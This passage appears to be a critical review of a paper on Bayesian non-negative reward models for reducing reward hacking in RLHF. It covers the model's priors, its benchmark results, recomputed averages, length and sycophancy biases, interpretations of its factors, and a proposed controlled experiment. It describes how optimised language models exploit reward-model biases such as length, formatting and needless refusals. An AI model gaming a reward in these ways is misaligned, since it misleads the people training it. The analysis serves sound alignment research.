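| The model has a police indicator, and police appear in the demonstrations | An open number of features, since the model can add "fast and police nearby" |
| The model has the indicator, but the training environment has no police | Only a cautious rule, and only if enough posterior samples contain the combination |
| The model has no police indicator | Neither an open number of features nor caution based on the posterior |

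## Testing a reward model for hacking: a Bayesian factor model for language models

Nobody has run the highway test, but researchers have tested a related reward model for language models, the Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM). Zhibin Duan, Guowei Rong and colleagues describe it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (ICML 2026). BNRM splits a reward into factors that could each stand for a value dimension, and it puts a prior on them. It doesn't infer the number of factors, so even a perfect result would not show that inferring it helps.

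### How BNRM scores an answer

The reward for an answer is

r = θ · Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

where θ lists how strongly the answer activates each of 1,024 factors, and Φ lists the factors' weights, which are the same for every answer. None of these numbers can be negative. (In the earlier formula r = Φw, Φ stood for the features. Here it stands for the weights.) People's choices between two answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

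To score an answer, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the prompt and the answer through a language model, which turns them into a long list of numbers.
2. Small one-layer networks convert this list into a scale λ and a shape κ for each factor. The scale passes through a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so some factors switch off completely.
3. It draws each activation from a Weibull distribution with that scale and shape.
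4. It draws each weight in Φ from a Weibull distribution of its own, multiplies and adds up.

The Weibull distributions approximate the posterior, which has no convenient formula. A draw from one is

θ = λ (−log(1 − u))^(1/κ)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This is a smooth function of λ and κ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust both, along with the language model underneath. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

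−log σ(r₁ − r₂) + η (KL_θ + KL_Φ)

Here r₁ is the reward of the preferred answer, σ is the logistic function, and the KL terms measure how far the Weibull distributions are from the priors. Duan and colleagues set η to 0.00001.

Two details of the printed algorithm could mislead an implementer. It divides the scale by exp(Γ(1 + 1/κ)), although dividing by Γ(1 + 1/κ) would give the distribution the intended mean, and it reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL terms. The released code is probably a safer guide.

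### Why it is not a nonparametric model

The number of factors, 1,024, is a design choice, apparently inherited from an earlier reward model with a hidden layer of the same size. Each activation and weight has a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 1, which is an exponential distribution with mean 1. Under this prior, about 1,014 of the 1,024 weights exceed 0.01, and doubling the number of factors doubles the expected total weight.

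A small change to the prior would leave the number of factors open. If each of K weights had a gamma prior with shape γ/K instead of 1, the total weight would have the same distribution for every K. At γ = 1, only about four weights would exceed 0.01 on average, however large K was. The finite models behind the Dirichlet process and the Indian buffet process use α/K in the same way. As K grows, the prior on the weights approaches a nonparametric prior called the gamma process.

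The KL term from BNRM's gamma priors pushes activations and weights away from zero, although Duan and colleagues credit the priors with making the factors sparse. For a Weibull distribution with a given shape and mean m, this term equals m − log m plus a constant, which is smallest at m = 1 and grows without limit as m approaches zero. Any sparsity in BNRM must therefore come from the ReLU function and the preference data.

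The push is also very weak. Duan and colleagues report the weights of three of the 20 heaviest factors, all about 0.03. Holding all 1,024 weights at 0.03 instead of 1 adds about 0.026 to the training loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. Standard variational inference on 40,000 comparisons would multiply KL_Φ by 1/40,000, which is not far from η. But it would multiply KL_θ by 1, so BNRM gives the prior on individual answers 100,000 times less influence than standard inference would.

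### Accuracy on held-out preferences

Duan and colleagues first measured how often the reward models picked the answer that people or other judges had preferred. They trained the models on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested them on held-out pairs and other benchmarks, including RewardBench. The competing methods included GRM and InfoRM. GRM, introduced in the 2024 paper *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keeps training the reward model to generate text. InfoRM compresses the model's internal representation.

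| Base model and training pairs | Test | Bradley-Terry | GRM | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 64.5% | 66.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 76.6% | 78.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 77.5% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 79.5% |

BNRM's advantage is largest with a weak base model and little data. With only 1,000 training pairs, it matched the RewardBench score of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on 20,000. With the better base model and ten times the data, GRM matched BNRM on Unified-Feedback and InfoRM beat it on RewardBench. Adding BNRM to a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters raised the RewardBench score from 93.1% to 93.6%.

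Some of BNRM's advantage may come from a higher learning rate rather than from its factors. Duan and colleagues state that all settings except η follow GRM's, but their table shows BNRM's learning rate as five times the baselines' on the Gemma models and ten times on the larger model. They do not report an ordinary model trained at the higher rate. BNRM still scored 72.7% on RewardBench with η at a tenth of its usual value, so the strength of the prior seems to matter little there.

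BNRM's lead over GRM also depends on which version of GRM is the baseline. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) includes a version with a linear final layer that scored 69.5% after training on the same 40,000 pairs, which would halve the lead. RewardBench scores are noisy. On Gemma-2-2B with 40,000 pairs, BNRM scored 79.7% with the original labels and 80.6% after the researchers reversed a quarter of them.

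### Length and style

RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose superficial biases, has a "Hard" subset in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted. On this subset, as mentioned earlier, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM, even though BNRM was not explicitly trained to ignore length.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter under optimisation. If reward and length are jointly normal across the answers to a prompt, the best-scoring of 405 answers is longer than average by about 3 standard deviations times the correlation. That comes to 1.4 standard deviations for the ordinary model and 0.4 for BNRM. (The published correlations mix answers to different prompts, so the real figures could differ.)

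But the lower correlation with length did little to help BNRM choose the better answer. On the Hard subset, where the worse answer is long and neatly formatted and the better one is plain, its accuracy was about 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model and 50% for random guessing. A reward model can have a fairly low overall correlation with length and still favor long, formatted answers in close comparisons.

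An optimiser could also exploit biases other than length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that length bias, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and certain orders of answers. No independent group seems to have replicated BNRM's results or tested it for these other biases.

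### Choosing the best of 405 answers

The most direct test of reward hacking in the BNRM paper is best-of-N selection. For each of 1,000 prompts, Duan and colleagues generated N answers and kept the one with the highest learned reward. They then scored that answer with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. They measured the strength of selection by

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

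which is 0 for a single answer and about 5 for 405.

On Gemma-2-2B, the answers BNRM selected received the highest gold scores, and those the ordinary model selected received the lowest. Duan and colleagues describe the ordinary model as severely hacked and BNRM as still in line with the gold reward. They also note that the ordinary model gave its selected answers the highest learned scores, but this is weak evidence of hacking, because different reward models can use different scales and still select the same answers.

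The gold model is a weak stand-in for people here because it was trained on Unified-Feedback, which also supplied BNRM's training comparisons. If those comparisons favour long answers or lists, the gold model may favour them too, and its scores would not reveal the hacking. Shared errors limit ensembles in the same way. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and examines in what sense a true reward exists when nobody observes it directly.

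Selecting from 405 answers is also fairly mild optimisation. In the experiments with GRM, the gold scores of some competing models stopped rising or fell once KL passed 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers. When those experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a language model against the same rewards, the gold scores of the competing methods began to fall early in training. Duan and colleagues also trained language models with PPO but did not report how a gold score changed during training.

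### Training a language model on the reward

For the PPO test, Duan and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter BNRM to train two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Llama 3 model that had not been through RLHF. They then measured accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The paper reports gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the same models before PPO, but a mistake in the averages affects both figures.

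The printed averages for the untrained models and all the competing methods match those in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which shares an author with the BNRM paper. That earlier table includes a ninth benchmark, ProcessBench, on which the untrained models scored only 25% and 4%. The BNRM paper leaves out ProcessBench but keeps the nine-benchmark averages for everything except BNRM. Averaging the same eight benchmarks in every column gives a different picture:

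| Reward used for training | Llama-3.1, printed | Llama-3.1, recomputed | Llama 3, printed | Llama 3, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 62.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Skywork, an open reward model | 63.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| PoE, corrected for length | 63.1 | 67.5 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| ALBM, corrected for length | 63.9 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
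| InfoRM | 62.8 | 67.4 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |

The gains are therefore about 7.5 and 0.2 points. On the Llama 3 model, BNRM did worse than four of the five competing rewards. It improved instruction-following by 7.5 points but lost 11.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Two benchmarks account for 94% of the gain on Llama-3.1. Accuracy rose by 39.4 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 16.8 points on Race, a test of reading comprehension. Scores on the other six benchmarks rose by an average of 0.6 points. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is very unlikely to have taught the model so many new facts, so it probably led the model to present its answers in a form that the scoring program recognised more often. That may be useful, but it is little evidence about reward hacking.

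The method in the 2025 paper, which trains a reward model to hide specified biases, averages 71.0 and 64.9 on the same eight benchmarks. The BNRM comparison does not include this method, but BNRM scored higher than it on Llama-3.1 and lower on Llama 3.

### Judgments by GPT-4.1 and two people

In Arena-Hard, a strong language model compares two systems' answers to a set of difficult prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama-3.1 trained on BNRM won 50% of the comparisons with the untrained version, lost 22% and tied the rest. This shows that training on BNRM helped, but not that it helped more than training on another reward would have. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives a more useful comparison because it includes policies trained on five different rewards and reports the average length of their answers. Duan and colleagues did not report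 lengths, so a preference for longer answers could explain some of the wins.

Two people with PhDs also judged 50 of the pairs without knowing which model had written which answer:

| Judge | BNRM-trained model wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

If ties are left out, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Person 1's more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as Person 2's about 2% of the time. Duan and colleagues average the two people's results and report a 51% win rate. That average hides their disagreement over how often the trained model was worse, the outcome that matters most for reward hacking.

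### What the factors represent

Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe some of the most heavily weighted factors, based on the answers that activated them most. One factor activates on step-by-step instructions and lists and, according to GPT-5, captures style more than correctness. Another activates on very short answers. Optimisation tends to exaggerate surface features like these.

Factor 343 is more worrying. GPT-5 labelled it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply" because it activates on both needless refusals and explicit instructions for causing harm. The strongest example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Activations and weights cannot be negative, so the factor can only add reward. It adds 0.97 × 0.0302, or about 0.03, to the balloon answer's score. Such answers can still rank low if they get less reward from other factors, but an optimiser that strengthened this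 factor alone would raise the score.

Adding 0.03 to the reward raises the odds of winning a comparison by only 3%. If other factors contribute similar amounts, a reward gap of 1 requires more than 30 of them, so naming a handful explains little of the reward.

The paper states that seven families of factors reappeared in every setting. Its own table, with the number of factors in each family, has four gaps:

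| Family | Main run | New seed 1 | New seed 2 | Other base model | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shallow answers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety refusals | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Concise mathematics | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meaningless output | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complying with unsafe requests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

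Only four families appear in all five columns. Some factors also belong to more than one family, so they do not separate the different behaviours they cover. With the first new seed, factor 823 covers both refusing for safety and complying with unsafe requests. With the other base model, factor 146 covers shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance.

### A uniqueness claim that fails

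Duan and colleagues also argue that the factors are mathematically guaranteed to be unique, apart from their order and scale. They cite *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022), which studies when a table of non-negative numbers has only one factorisation into two smaller non-negative tables. But Gillis and Rajkó assume that the number of factors equals the rank of the table. BNRM has 1,024 factors, while its rewards form a single column, which has rank 1.

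One of the theorems that Gillis and Rajkó review rules uniqueness out directly. In a unique factorisation, no factor may be nonzero everywhere that another one is. In BNRM each factor has just one weight, so any two factors with nonzero weights break this rule. The proof also shows how to construct an alternative, by moving some weight off one factor and adding that factor's activation to another's:

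| Answer | Clear, polite | Reward with weights 2 and 1 | New factors | Reward with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 2 | 3 |

Both descriptions give every answer the same reward, although answer A has one good quality in the original description and two in the new one. The neural network and the training procedure may still favour one description over another, but the gaps and overlaps in the table of families suggest that they do not do so reliably.

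### A comparison that would isolate the number

To find out whether inferring the number of factors reduces hacking, researchers would have to change that and little else. All the reward models should start from the same language model, and each should get an equally careful search for its learning rate. Six versions would be enough:

| Version | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward | The baseline at a well-chosen learning rate |
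| 1,024 non-negative factors, no prior and no random draws | The effect of the ReLU function and non-negativity |
| 16 factors with a prior | Whether too few factors cause hacking |
| 128 factors with a prior | Whether a moderate guess is good enough |
| 1,024 factors with a prior | Whether spare factors do any harm |
| Open number, with the shape γ/K prior | The effect of inferring the number |

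The open version will probably use fewer factors per answer than the version with 1,024. Researchers should therefore tune a penalty on the fixed versions until all versions activate about the same number, as far as their size allows. Otherwise they could mistake a benefit of sparsity for a benefit of inferring the number of factors. The prior also needs more weight than it has in BNRM, where it is too weak to influence the result. A single total reward cannot determine how many factors produced it, so the data should record who made each comparison. The model can then give each person their own weights on the shared factors.

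Other models could serve as controls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) reports that estimating uncertainty about the weights of an ordinary reward model was enough on its own to reduce hacking in best-of-N selection. If this method does as well as the open version, the benefit comes from uncertainty and not from factors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang et al., 2026) also reports less hacking, from a reward model trained on both comparisons and several objectives. That suggests a control with a fixed list of objectives named by people.

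Researchers should plant some of the biases themselves, so that they are known in advance. The 2025 debiasing study added "Yes, you are right." to some answers, placing it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. An open model may well give this phrase a separate factor and reward it, because the phrase helps predict the labels. Researchers should also plant a real value that needs an extra factor, for instance by including some people who care strongly about an attribute that the others ignore, and check whether optimisation sacrifices that value.

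The optimisation should get stronger in steps, by choosing the best answer from samples of one to at least 10,000 and by testing many checkpoints of PPO. At each step, people should judge the answers without knowing which reward model was used, and automatic checks should also be run on tasks such as mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Fifty pairs are far too few, because detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons, not counting ties.

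The test needs modest computing time by comparison. Duan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter BNRM in 11.9 hours, 1.3% longer than an ordinary reward model takes, so five runs of each version would take about 15 days on the same hardware. The result would favour an open number of factors if that version kept improving in people's judgment after the best fixed version had begun to decline. If 1,024 factors with the same sparsity did equally well, a generous fixed limit would be the simpler choice.
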